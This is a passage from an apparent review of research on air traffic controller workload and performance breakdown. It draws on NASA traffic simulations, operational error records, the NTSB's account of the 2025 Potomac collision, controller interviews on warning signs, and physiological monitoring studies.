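In the low-high-low runs, the longest delays came in the last period, after the traffic had eased. The researchers had planned three conflicts for that period, and they suggest that controllers let the schedule slip to deal with them. The controllers may also have been tired, or the peak may have had a delayed effect on performance, which correlations between workload and performance at the same moment would miss. The design can't separate these explanations.

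Workload rose slightly before the traffic did and fell slightly after it. Controllers also rated workload higher after a peak (3.33) than before it (2.78), which is hysteresis in the loose sense of an after-effect. But the quiet period in the high-low-high runs also followed a busy one, and controllers rated its workload at only 2.87, so the peak alone doesn't explain the higher rating. Fatigue may, since controllers in the low-high-low runs reported more of it in each period.

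None of this tests what happens when controllers can no longer cope. The highest average workload rating was about 4 out of 6, and the controllers delivered about 90 per cent of the arrivals within 30 seconds of their scheduled time. At least within that range, workload was a poor predictor of performance.

### Double and triple traffic

In another NASA simulation, Homola (2008) raised traffic well past what people could handle and counted the losses of separation. The nine participants in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* were four retired controllers, four pilots who had recently finished an aviation degree and a student preparing to train as a controller. They worked two adjoining sectors with a total of about 30 aircraft, the normal number, or with 60 or 90. Each 30-minute run contained conflicts that would end in a loss of separation if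 nobody acted. Conflicts grow faster than traffic, so doubling the traffic produced about four times as many conflicts and tripling it produced eight or nine times as many.

The participants' only job was to resolve conflicts. Software detected the conflicts and listed them all, with the most urgent first. In the manual runs, the participants had to work out the solutions themselves.

| Aircraft | Built-in conflicts per run | Losses of separation per run | Average workload (1–7) |
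|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 or 8 | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| 60 | About 32 | 1.81 | 2.57 |
| 90 | 61 or 73 | 28.19 | 5.12 |

Losses of separation came to about 1 per cent of the built-in conflicts at normal traffic, 6 per cent at double and 42 per cent at triple. These shares are approximate because resolving one conflict can create another. For each added conflict, performance fell about five times as much between double and triple traffic as between normal and double. The decline was clearly out of proportion to taskload and looks more like a plateau followed by a fall.

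It is unclear whether performance fell abruptly, because no traffic level between 60 and 90 aircraft was tested. Participants might have collapsed at 65 or got steadily worse all the way to 90. A fixed limit on how fast they could resolve conflicts would be enough to explain the result. At triple traffic, they faced an average of 67 conflicts and avoided about 39 losses of separation, or one every 46 seconds. Someone who could resolve at most 39 conflicts in half an hour would manage all 32 at double traffic and fail to resolve 28 at triple. At 45 conflicts, that person would fail to resolve only 6. Each conflict beyond 39 would add one failure, so performance would worsen steadily from that point rather than collapse.

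The simulation also left out much of what could make a real breakdown more sudden. When a conflict was less than two minutes away, it disappeared from the list and the participant moved on to the next, so late work couldn't pile up and create more work, as it does in Rudolph and Repenning's model. But participants also couldn't hold aircraft outside the sector or ask a colleague for help, so a real controller might reach the limit later.

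Participants could stop if they felt overwhelmed, and one retired controller gave up in both manual runs at triple traffic. Homola excluded this person from the count of losses, so the averages leave out one of the clearest failures. The other eight averaged 28 losses with a standard deviation of 9.4, so the losses were spread across the group rather than concentrated in a few people who failed completely.

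The double-traffic runs are more useful for judging whether workload ratings give enough warning. Participants lost separation almost twice in half an hour, which would be a serious failure in a real control room, but their average workload rating was 2.57 out of 7. The highest rating in each run averaged only 3.67. Workload was higher than in normal traffic, as Hancock and Warm would expect, but safety had worsened at the same time. Anyone who waited for ratings in the upper half of the scale would have acted only after several losses of separation.

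Real controllers have to find conflicts as well as solve them. In *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Workload Under Mature Free Flight*, Duley, Masalonis and colleagues (2001) tested controllers monitoring a sector with 11 or 17 aircraft, whose pilots kept their own separation. The controllers had difficulty detecting conflicts, but two traffic levels are too few to show the shape of any decline. If finding conflicts takes time, Homola's participants had an easier task than a real controller with the same traffic, and their limit was probably higher than a real controller's.

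Homola repeated the runs with software that suggested a solution to each conflict. Participants could accept, change or reject the suggestion. Losses at triple traffic fell from 28 to 4 per run, and average workload fell from 5.12 to 2.88. Because each conflict took less time, participants could handle far more of them.

They also relied more on the software's suggestions as traffic grew. At normal traffic, they asked for one in 73 per cent of cases and changed 9 per cent of those they got. At triple traffic, they asked in 96 per cent of cases and changed only 3 per cent. They rated the suggestions less acceptable at triple traffic, at 5.7 out of 7 compared with 6.6, but accepted more of them, probably because they no longer had time to work out anything better.

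## Do real control failures happen at the limit of load?

Researchers can set the traffic in a simulator and wait for controllers to fail, but with real failures they have to work backwards from the error to the load at the time. Most recorded errors happened in light or moderate traffic, which seems to count against overload as the usual cause. The records are little help in judging whether controllers fail more often near their limit, because they leave out how long controllers spent at each level of traffic. Accident investigators can reconstruct the load minute by minute, as they did after a collision near Washington in 2025, but they can't test whether the accident would have happened with fewer aircraft.

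### Errors in light and heavy traffic

The FAA calls a controller's loss of separation between aircraft an operational error. Such errors are rare. American en route centres recorded 430 in 1993 while handling about 37 million aircraft, according to *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997).

In the first study in Rodgers's *An Examination of the Operational Error Database for Air Route Traffic Control* (1993), Schroeder and Nye analysed a much larger set of about 2,040 incidents at 22 centres from 1985 to 1988, including some in which an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without approval. The controller had at most 6 aircraft in 31 per cent of the incidents, 7 to 11 in 45 per cent, and 12 or more in 24 per cent. Investigators rated the traffic as average or easier in nearly two-thirds of them. *The Relationship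 of Sector Characteristics to Operational Errors* (Rodgers, Mogford and Mogford, 1998) describes three older studies that also found most errors at light or moderate load, one of 564 American errors from 1974 to 1976 and two from Canada.

The severity of errors was also unrelated to the number of aircraft in the second study in Rodgers's collection, which covers 1,053 errors from 1988 to 1991. However, the result doesn't cover near-collisions, because the researchers excluded the 15 errors in which aircraft passed within half a mile and 500 feet of each other. These were the most severe errors, but there were too few to analyse.

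The kind of mistake did change with traffic. Schroeder and Nye found that 37 per cent of the incidents in the heaviest traffic involved problems with computer entries or the paper strips that record each flight, compared with 16 per cent in the lightest. A busy controller might well put off these tasks. Communication mistakes, such as failing to catch a wrong readback, played a part in about 30 per cent of incidents whatever the traffic.

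The National Research Council cites a 1997 study by Endsley and Rodgers as apparent evidence that errors become more common as workload rises, at least when it is already high. In the study, 20 controllers at the Atlanta centre watched re-creations of 14 real errors. The researchers paused each re-creation two minutes before the error and again when it happened, and the controllers rated the workload higher at the second pause. Endsley and Rodgers acknowledge that the error itself may have raised the ratings. Every re-creation also ended in an error, so the study had no uneventful periods for comparison.

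Their more useful result is that when more aircraft were on the screen, the controllers remembered a smaller share of them and knew less about the ones they did remember, but were no worse at identifying which pairs had lost separation or were about to. They seem to have kept track of the most important information at the expense of the rest, much as controllers do when they adapt to load, although here they were only watching and didn't have to give instructions.

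Rodgers and colleagues studied 85 errors at Atlanta from 1992 to 1995. Controllers were handling an average of 8.0 aircraft when the errors occurred, compared with a usual average of 6.5 for the same sectors, measured over three busy days.

That difference doesn't require overload. Suppose each aircraft carries the same small risk of an error, however many others are present. Errors would still be more common in busy periods, because those contain more aircraft. If the number of aircraft averages *m* with a standard deviation of *d*, the average number present when an error happens is:

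*m* + *d*² / *m*

With an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 3.1, this comes to 8.0. Rodgers and colleagues don't report how much a sector's traffic varied from hour to hour, but 3.1 is plausible, since the standard deviation at the time of the errors was 2.9. If the risk depended on the number of pairs of aircraft, the gap would be larger, again without any controller reaching a limit.

In 73 per cent of the Atlanta errors, investigators judged that the controller hadn't known the error was developing. They typically made that judgement when the controller had acted late or not at all, so the figure may include controllers who saw the conflict but had no time to deal with it. Some of these errors may therefore reflect overload rather than inattention.

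### The missing hours

Schroeder and Nye's percentages show how errors were distributed across traffic levels. To calculate the risk at each level, one would have to divide the errors by the hours controllers spent at that level, but Schroeder and Nye didn't have those hours. The table combines their percentages with two invented examples of how controllers could have divided their time among the levels. A relative error rate of 1 is the average for all hours.

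| Aircraft | Share of errors | Share of time if traffic is mostly light | Relative error rate | Share of time if traffic is mostly heavy | Relative error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 31% | 60% | 0.5 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 7–11 | 45% | 35% | 1.3 | 40% | 1.1 |
| 12 or more | 24% | 5% | 4.8 | 40% | 0.6 |

The error records alone can't show whether busy hours are riskier, because that depends on how often traffic is heavy. The same records would make an hour with 12 or more aircraft about nine times as risky as an hour with 6 or fewer if traffic is mostly light, but would make the busiest hours the safest if traffic is mostly heavy.

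The Atlanta figures make the first case more likely. Controllers who divided their time as in the second case would handle an average of at least 7.8 aircraft, well above Atlanta's 6.5. So the error rate probably rises with traffic, though this inference relies on one centre and a traffic survey from several years later. Three broad bands can't show whether the rise is steady or begins suddenly at some threshold.

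Even after accounting for hours worked, heavy traffic might look safer than it would be for a controller working alone. At Atlanta, one controller usually works a quiet sector, and a second and sometimes a third join as traffic builds. Three controllers sharing twelve aircraft may each have less work than one controller handling seven. A supervisor who adds staff in time also prevents the failures that a researcher would want to count.

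Another approach is to compare each error with the minutes just before it. Rodgers and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which Rodgers and Manning did this for 12 of the Atlanta errors. Around the time of the error, controllers took longer to accept aircraft from other sectors and accepted them at a lower rate than in the preceding eight and a half minutes. Either a growing queue of tasks or a conflict that took up all of the controller's attention would have this effect, and 12 errors are too few to tell which was more common.

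### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reconstructs the traffic from radar and radio recordings.

The airport's tower has a local controller, who handles take-offs and landings, and a separate position for helicopters. That night one controller did both jobs. Under the tower's procedures, the helicopter position was normally supposed to be separate until 9.30 on weekday evenings, but supervisors could combine the two. The positions had been combined since 3.40 that afternoon. Some controllers preferred this in light traffic because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague.

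| Time before the collision | Aircraft | Helicopters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

Arrivals for the main runway were too close together to let waiting aircraft take off between them. The controller asked the airliner's crew to land instead on a shorter runway, which the wind also favoured. This made room for departures, but the new approach crossed the helicopter's route.

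About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes the helicopter's pilots responsible for watching the airliner and keeping clear of it. The controller agreed and turned to an aircraft waiting to take off. He intended to tell the airliner's crew about the helicopter too, but didn't.

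In the last two minutes, the controller and the pilots made 29 transmissions. Radio calls took up 60 per cent of his time, compared with 49 per cent over the last 18 minutes. A medical helicopter had to call twice because the controller was speaking during its first call. Its second call overlapped with one from an arriving airliner, which had to call three times. The controller was talking to that airliner when the collision happened.

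These repeats are a small, real example of congestion creating more work. The tower's radio arrangement may have contributed, because helicopters and aeroplanes used different frequencies. Wilson (2026) points out in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the safety board, that pilots on one frequency couldn't hear pilots on the other, which would have made it harder for them to wait for a gap.

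About 20 seconds before the collision, an automatic alert sounded in the tower. The controller should have warned both crews where the other aircraft was and told them how to avoid it. Instead, he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the microphone switch at that moment and blocked the words "pass behind".

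The NTSB suggests the controller asked this question because it took less mental effort than a full warning. If so, he had switched to an easier method that was no longer safe, which is how breakdown starts. But a controller with only a few aircraft might also ask a short question when surprised by an alert.

### Why nobody split the positions

The controller told investigators that 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had about 10 aircraft, he was "starting to become a little overwhelmed." He thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller, but a helicopter left the area and the traffic became manageable again. Three qualified controllers were on a break, and the supervisor said there were enough people to staff both positions. Ten minutes would probably have been enough to bring one of them in.

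The feeling of strain didn't last, however. Traffic later built up again, and the collision happened at most three and a half minutes after the controller reached 10 aircraft for the second time. The NTSB infers that he probably felt overwhelmed again in the last two minutes, but he remembered the workload decreasing around then. If his memory is accurate, he felt more strained with 10 aircraft than with 12.

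He also said that he would have asked for the positions to be split if two more helicopters had arrived, but they never did. There were five helicopters both at the first peak and 90 seconds before the collision, while the number of aeroplanes rose from five to seven. His rule was reasonable, but it was based on helicopters and didn't account for the added aeroplanes.

The NTSB found nothing in the tower's procedures or training documents about how or when a controller should ask for relief. The controller had to set his own threshold for asking and keep checking his workload against it during the busiest part of the evening.

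The supervisor could have split the positions without being asked. He was listening to the controller's transmissions over a speaker, but thought the tower was handling only "one helicopter at a time". He later rated the traffic 3 for volume and 2 for complexity on a scale of 1 to 5. The controller rated it 4 for volume and 3 or 4 for complexity.

By then the supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours without a required break, and the NTSB concludes that he was probably less alert. About ten minutes before the collision, the facility sending arrivals to the tower phoned to ask whether it could stop spacing them four miles apart, and he agreed. The airliner already had its place in the sequence, but the supervisor gave up a way of limiting traffic at about the time the controller was feeling strained.

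A more attentive supervisor might have noticed that the controller was transmitting more often. His transmissions rose from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7, but only in the last three minutes. That left little time to fetch a colleague, brief them and hand over the helicopters. The assistant controller was already in the room and could have watched for conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing, which the NTSB says could have waited.

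### One accident and the shape of a curve

The controller's workload was only one of several causes. The first cause the NTSB gives is the FAA's decision to run a helicopter route close to a runway approach, along with its failure to review the route or act on recommendations about collision risk. The NTSB also blames the air traffic system for relying too heavily on visual separation. A former manager of the tower told investigators that the tower relied on pilots for this "99% of the time".

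The helicopter crew probably mistook another aircraft for the airliner. Because of poor radio reception, they hadn't heard that the airliner was "circling" to the other runway. They were also flying above the route's maximum altitude. The Army hadn't made sure that its pilots knew how inaccurate an altimeter could be and still meet the required standard.

If the crew had seen the airliner and passed behind it, the controller's workload would have been almost the same, and he might have been judged to have handled 12 aircraft successfully. The timing of the collision therefore doesn't show where his limit was. It also doesn't show that he would have coped with fewer aircraft. The crew had told him that they could see the airliner, and this arrangement nearly always worked, so he had little reason to keep checking on them and might have trusted them to avoid it even if he had been handling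 only six aircraft.

A curve also needs measurements at several levels of load, including times when nothing went wrong. Nobody investigated the evenings when a controller at the same tower had 12 aircraft and they all landed safely. Even for the night of the collision, the curve's shape depends on which part of the controller's work is measured. He was handling more radio calls than before and still clearing aircraft to take off, so his output hadn't collapsed, but he had left out a required warning to the airliner.

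### A forgotten aircraft

In 1991, a controller at Los Angeles put a commuter aircraft on a runway to wait for take-off, forgot about it and cleared a USAir 737 to land on the same runway, where the two collided. A controller can forget an aircraft in light traffic as well as heavy. Forgetting doesn't feel like strain, and if anything the work seems easier with one fewer aircraft to think about. A supervisor would therefore get no warning of this kind of failure from the controller's own sense of overload.

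The case isn't clear evidence of failure at low load, though. The National Research Council notes that the official investigation listed high workload among the contributing causes. High workload may have made the controller more likely to forget, even if they hadn't reached a limit.

Reports that pilots and controllers submit to NASA suggest that distraction causes lapses more often than high workload does. Endsley and Rodgers describe a 1996 analysis by Jones and Endsley of 33 incidents involving controllers. The most common lapse in perception was failing to check available information. Distraction by another task accounted for 53 per cent of these failures and high workload for 18 per cent. Reporting is voluntary, so the true proportions may differ. "Distraction" can also cover both a controller with too many aircraft and one absorbed by a single awkward problem in a nearly empty sector.

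## What signs come before breakdown, and can anyone act on them?

Error reports rarely record what the controller noticed or felt in the minutes before the error, so researchers have asked controllers what signs they look for in themselves and each other. Edwards, Sharples and colleagues interviewed 22 en-route controllers at the Maastricht centre in the Netherlands (*Identifying Markers of Performance Decline in Air Traffic Controllers*). Edwards, Seely and colleagues asked similar questions of 65 American controllers, 23 in towers, 22 in approach control and 20 en route (*Behavioral Indicators in Air Traffic Control*). All the Maastricht controllers and all but one of the Americans, a new trainee, already knew the idea that certain signs show when a controller is near a limit.

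### Losing the picture in stages

The Maastricht controllers said that in busy traffic they lose the picture gradually. "It starts off by just falling behind a bit," one said, and they lose the picture if the delay builds up too far. Edwards and colleagues distinguish between losing the picture and having lost it. The table adds their signs of high workload as an earlier stage, although the controllers did not rank those signs.

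| Stage | What the controller notices | What a colleague can see |
|---|---|---|
| High workload | Plans cover fewer minutes; no backup plan; calls come as a surprise | Fidgeting; leaning towards the screen; missed actions; overlooked aircraft |
| Losing the picture | Trouble choosing priorities; working out an instruction while giving it; tunnel vision | Slow work; falling behind; missed calls |
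| Picture lost | Everything is a surprise; no plan; no solution in sight; panic | Silence; head zigzagging across the screen; unsafe clearances; not knowing who is calling |

Planning less far ahead is a weak sign by itself, because controllers also do it as a normal way of adapting to load. The controller in the imagined sector plans only the next few minutes at midday and still has a margin of 15 aircraft an hour. Losing the backup plan is more serious, because the controller then has nothing ready if a pilot climbs too slowly. A call that surprises the controller suggests that their mental picture of the traffic already has a gap, because a controller who knows what an aircraft needs next usually expects to hear from it. Missed actions are already errors, even if they do no harm. By the time a controller falls silent or gives an unsafe clearance (a permission or instruction to a pilot),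 breakdown has begun. The best chance to act is probably between the first surprises and the first unsafe clearance.

The American controllers described mostly the same signs, whichever type of facility they worked in. They also mentioned mixing up call signs, typing very loudly, stamping on the foot pedal and saying "say again" more often. Some controllers stop hearing readbacks, which is part of breakdown rather than a warning of it, because they have dropped a check that keeps traffic safe.

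One of the Americans explained that the loss speeds up because, while the controller concentrates on a problem with one aircraft, four more arrive and there is no time to plan for them. This resembles Rudolph and Repenning's loop, in which a growing backlog slows people down.

A controller could pass through the early stages of breakdown while keeping every aircraft separated, and then lose separation several times in a few minutes. If the controllers are right, there could be some warning in busy traffic even before a breakdown this sudden.

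### Sudden loss in light traffic

Controllers in both studies said they can suddenly lose their mental picture of the traffic when it is light. One at Maastricht remembered eating a sandwich, thinking the work was done, when in fact the controller and a colleague had both forgotten about an aircraft. An American team let a tanker aircraft fly further than usual before turning, began to chat, and then found it 20 miles past where it should have been.

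The difference probably arises because an overloaded controller falls behind task by task, and someone could notice each delay, whereas a distracted controller stops looking.

Controllers did list signs of low workload. They sit back, talk to colleagues, let problems develop for longer and sometimes create complicated situations to relieve boredom. The Americans were also more willing to approve short cuts, which put aircraft where controllers don't expect them. But these signs are evidence of a risky period, not of an approaching lapse. A controller might sit back and chat through many quiet shifts without forgetting an aircraft. The Maastricht controllers also found it easier to recover the picture in light traffic, so the loss that comes with the least warning is usually easier to repair.

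### Noticing it in yourself and in others

At Maastricht, controllers who felt uncomfortable would often switch to a safer way of working before their performance suffered. If they didn't notice the discomfort, an outward sign might still alert them. One controller said that in busy traffic a controller starts to talk fast, somebody says "say again", and the controller realizes and slows down. If the controller misses that too, a colleague has to notice. The interviewees thought that performance was more likely to decline if neither of them noticed.

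Controllers in both studies found the signs easier to spot in colleagues than in themselves. Neither study tested why, but one possible reason is that controllers can see a colleague's flushed face and not their own. Another is that tunnel vision narrows what controllers take in, presumably including evidence about their own state. Three of the 22 controllers at Maastricht said they just knew when they were reaching a limit but could not say how, so they would have trouble telling a supervisor or a trainee what to look for.

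Colleagues can also notice signs of discomfort when a controller changes how they work. One Maastricht controller assumed that anyone being extra careful felt a need to be. Such a controller is uncomfortable but still aware of it, which is safer than being overloaded and carrying on as before.

Trainees are at a disadvantage because nobody formally teaches these signs, and controllers seldom discuss them. For *Qualitative Insights on Stressors, Stress Mitigation, and Recovery Strategies*, Day, Winsett and colleagues (2026) interviewed six experts in controller training for the US Federal Aviation Administration. One said that beginners concentrate on one or two skills and miss what is happening elsewhere. Another described a "snowball effect", in which something unexpected or forgotten leads to panic. Trainees also have to learn to work ahead with several plans in reserve, and until they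 make backup plans, they can't use the loss of one as a warning.

### What the interviews leave open

The interviews show that controllers share ideas about the signs, but they don't show that the signs predict failure. The researchers asked which signs go with declining performance, so controllers recalled occasions that had gone badly. Someone who remembers a colleague fidgeting before an error may have forgotten the busy afternoons when the same colleague fidgeted and nothing went wrong. Nobody counted those afternoons, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

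The rate of false alarms could be high. The Maastricht list of stress signs includes speaking faster, louder and more quietly, and speaking slowly appears as a way of coping with stress, so almost any change in a controller's voice would count as a sign of stress or of coping with it. Sitting back appears both as a sign of low workload and as a way to reduce anxiety.

Nobody measured how long before a breakdown the signs appear. A controller might fall behind ten minutes before losing the picture, or only thirty seconds before, which would be too late to bring in a colleague.

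The agreement between the two studies is also weaker support than it seems, because Edwards led both and both gave controllers a prepared list of influences, such as workload and stress, to comment on. A representative of the controllers' union sat in on the American interviews, which may have affected how candid people were. Edwards and colleagues call for research on whether the Maastricht signs are valid and reliable. Observers could, for example, watch simulator runs without knowing which would end in breakdown, and note when each sign appeared.

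### Readings from the brain, heart and eyes

Instruments could give a continuous record, which would show how early a signal changes and how often it gives a false alarm. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviews 34 studies of ways to detect failing attention, mostly in en-route control. Twenty used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Seventeen tracked the eyes and ten measured the heart. Most had 10 to 30 participants, and about a third relied on students or trainees. Aich and colleagues conclude that these methods are still far from usable in a control room.

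*DMG-GCN* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the stronger recent results, based on EEG from 21 trainees doing a simulated tower task at three levels of workload. The team trained a computer model on some of the trainees and tested it on one who was not in the training data, repeating this for all 21. The model identified the right level 80.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. Testing on new people matters because EEG signals vary a great deal from person to person.

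However, the three workload levels differed in the kind of work as well as its difficulty. At the lowest level, trainees could read the key information on the screen. At the middle level they had to remember what they heard, and at the highest they also faced conflicts between aircraft and did mental arithmetic. The model may therefore have detected reading or arithmetic rather than workload. The task also had no emergencies, and the study did not raise the load to the point where trainees lost control, so the 80 per cent figure does not show how accurately the model would predict breakdown.

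Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms if breakdown were rare. Suppose a controller is close to the limit for 10 minutes in every 1,000, and a monitor correctly classifies 80 per cent of the minutes in each state. It would sound an alarm in 8 of the 10 dangerous minutes and in 198 of the other 990. Only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be real, and a supervisor would soon stop responding to them.

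Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States*, had less success with EEG in a more realistic simulation. They were developing a European digital assistant that would predict a controller's state and adjust how much work it took over. As traffic rose from light to medium, three controllers' ratings of their own workload closely followed the number of aircraft (correlation 0.95). Two of them also blinked less, as people tend to do under load, while the third's recording had a gap. The EEG workload index rose slightly but did not follow the changes in traffic. Cañas and colleagues conclude that EEG alone varied too much between individuals to calibrate a general model. Three people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result shows how a method that works in a controlled task can fail in a realistic one.

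Combining several bodily signals may help detect strain. In *A multimodal and signals fusion approach*, Borghini, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) measured brain activity (EEG), heartbeat and sweating in 16 newly trained controllers during a one-hour simulation. In the middle half-hour, they added brief problems, such as the radar picture vanishing for 20 seconds. The last 15 minutes had no such problems, and both the controllers and observing experts rated stress as low. Yet the experts' efficiency ratings had not recovered, and an index combining the bodily signals stayed high. This index correlated with efficiency at −0.33, while an index based on EEG alone had almost no correlation with it.

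The combined index seems to have detected strain that everyone in the room had missed. But all 16 controllers faced the problems in the same order, and the researchers built the index by contrasting the first 15 minutes with the third 15 minutes, so tiredness or anything else that drifts over an hour could also have raised it. The index distinguished any two stress levels with slightly over 80 per cent accuracy, but the researchers tested it on other parts of the same session, not on a new day.

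Heart measurements are easier to take than EEG, but according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, researchers have generally used them to compare groups, shifts or traffic levels, not to score each controller continuously. With a 64-channel EEG system, a trained technician has to position every electrode and apply paste to it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers*, recorded 41 licensed controllers with such a system and developed a method that needs only three of the channels. However, they recorded in a quiet, enclosed room, unlike a working control centre.

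A monitor also has to identify whether a controller has too little to do or too much. Current systems do not reliably distinguish the two, according to Aich and colleagues. A supervisor who knew only that a controller's attention was failing would not know whether to take aircraft away.

### Why the measures disagree

Different measures of workload often don't rise and fall together, as Matthews, de Winter and Hancock show in *What do subjective workload scales really measure*. In one experiment, people's ratings and readings from five physiological sensors were largely unrelated to one another. Across several simulator studies, harder tasks sometimes made the heartbeat more variable and sometimes less. These results are evidence against researchers' common assumption that a demanding task raises one underlying quantity, workload, which then shows up in people's ratings, their bodies and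 their spare capacity.

They also list ten comparisons between workload ratings and performance on tasks that demanded close attention. People who reported more workload did significantly worse in only four of them. The strongest correlation was −0.35, so the ratings accounted for at most about 12 per cent of the variation in performance. People's opinions of how well they had done were a better guide, matching their actual performance to some extent in seven of the ten. A supervisor might therefore learn more by asking controllers whether they are keeping up than by asking how busy they are.

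These figures compare different people after a task, but a supervisor needs to follow one person over time. Matthews, de Winter and Hancock think ratings and performance may agree better within the same person, and the controllers in Cañas and colleagues' study did rate their workload higher as traffic grew.

The measures disagree partly because they are imprecise and partly because they respond to different things. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* points out that performance scores may not show rising difficulty when people adapt to the load. Ratings depend on how people see themselves, and bodily signals reflect emotion as well as mental effort.

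Matthews, de Winter and Hancock suggest two ways forward. Psychologists could work out which separate states the measures reflect, and replace the single idea of workload with those states. Or they could stop asking what a measure means and keep it if it predicts errors. The second approach suits a control room better, but it requires data on many errors, and serious errors are rare.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

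All these methods rely on an unusually high or low reading. Researchers could also measure how quickly a system returns to normal after a small disturbance. Near some tipping points, this recovery gets slower and slower, an effect called critical slowing down. For a controller, the disturbance might be having to repeat an instruction to a pilot, and the recovery time would be how long the controller takes to catch up.

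The cusp model shows why this happens. Suppose performance *y* moves towards its settled level at the rate:

d*y*/d*t* = *a* + *by* − *y*³

If something pushes performance a small distance *u* from its settled level *y*₀, that distance changes at the rate:

d*u*/d*t* = −(3*y*₀² − *b*)*u*

The term in brackets is the speed of recovery. For the rigid controller with *b* = 3, this speed is 9 at 70 aircraft an hour, where *y*₀ = 2. It falls to zero at 90 aircraft an hour, where *y*₀ = 1, so the controller no longer recovers.

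An observer could look for this without knowing the equation. When recovery is slow, each measurement resembles the one before it, so the correlation between successive measurements rises. This is called autocorrelation. The variance rises too, because new disturbances arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. Suppose an observer measures performance every 10 seconds, a disturbance takes *h* seconds to halve, and random disturbances with variance *s*² arrive between measurements. Then:

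Autocorrelation = 2^(−10/*h*)

Variance = *s*² / (1 − autocorrelation²)

The table applies this to the rigid controller, assuming that a disturbance halves in 10 seconds at 70 aircraft an hour.

| Aircraft per hour | Time for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation | Variance compared with 70 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 seconds | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 15 seconds | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| 85 | 22 seconds | 0.73 | 1.6 |
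| 89 | 54 seconds | 0.88 | 3.3 |

Most of the change in autocorrelation comes just before the tipping point. Ten minutes of recording gives 60 measurements, and the typical error in an autocorrelation based on so few is nearly 0.1. A supervisor could not reliably use it to tell 80 aircraft an hour from 85. If the hourly rate were rising by 5 aircraft every ten minutes, a controller handling 85 an hour would reach the limit before the next recording was complete.

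The method also fails when a sudden event pushes the system past a tipping point that was not getting closer, because recovery would look normal until the event. A storm that diverts 20 aircraft into the sector would do this, as would a chance cluster of calls like the one that caused a collapse in Rudolph and Repenning's simulation.

False alarms are possible too. Performance varies more when traffic becomes more irregular, even if the controller has plenty of margin. In NASA's study of rising and falling demand, controllers' timing became less consistent in the last busy period, but no breakdown followed. Changes of method also alter the pattern of performance, just when an observer is trying to compare it with the past. An ordinary queue recovers more slowly as utilisation approaches 100 per cent, although it has no second stable state. Slow recovery might therefore show that a controller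 has little time to spare without showing whether failure would be abrupt.

No one seems to have published a test of critical slowing down in controllers approaching overload. It does occur in simple human movements. People who alternate two fingers faster and faster eventually slip into moving them together, and they recover from a nudge more slowly as they approach that point. But researchers can measure a finger's position many times a second, whereas Cañas and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5 every three minutes, and judged the scale too coarse for analyzing autocorrelation. The delay before each reply to a pilot might be a better measure, since controllers talk to pilots constantly in heavy traffic.

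### How early each response must begin

Edwards and Lee, in *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, asked 12 retired Californian controllers how they had dealt with storms, equipment failures and emergencies. The controllers said more about the order of their responses than about exact times, so some of the timings in the table are inferred from how each response works.

| Response | When it must begin | What can prevent it |
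|---|---|---|
| Planning for a storm | Up to a day ahead | No forecast, or a wrong one |
| Traffic cap | Before the aircraft take off | Diversions from other sectors |
| Splitting a position | Minutes ahead | Nobody free to take over |
| Help from a colleague at the same position | As the controller starts to fall behind | The controller no longer hears the colleague |
| Going "back to basics" | While the controller can still set priorities | The controller doesn't notice the need |
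| Borrowing airspace | When most other options have run out | A neighbour with no room |
| Stopping departures | As a last resort | Too many aircraft already in the air |

Planners set a traffic cap in advance, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing strain, but it has to be far enough below the safe limit to absorb surprises. If a sector can safely take 90 aircraft an hour and a storm may divert another 20 into it, the cap can be no higher than 70. On most days, that wastes capacity. A fixed cap also doesn't adjust for complexity. One retired controller found 30 aircraft easy on a clear day but said five could be harder with bad weather and military traffic.

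New tools can make a traffic cap less safe if planners raise it assuming the tools will always save work. The retired controllers expected that in a thunderstorm they would stop sending routes to aircraft by data link and go back to the radio. Edwards and Lee call this a functional failure, because the equipment still works but no longer helps. The controller would then have to talk more while handling an amount of traffic that planners had judged safe only with the tool.

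Splitting a position between two controllers takes minutes because the second controller needs a briefing. Strain may also ease before anyone acts on it, as it did before the 2025 collision near Washington. With a rule for splitting positions based on expected traffic, no one would have to judge how long the strain will last.

A colleague at the same position already knows the traffic and can help much sooner. At Maastricht, the colleague helps a controller who is losing the picture rebuild it, and the controller depends on this help more as the picture gets worse. But controllers there also said that an overloaded colleague may not hear others. Help works best if it starts before the controller is overloaded and without a request. The retired controllers complained about passive assistants who had to be told what to do, because directing them takes attention the controller is short of.

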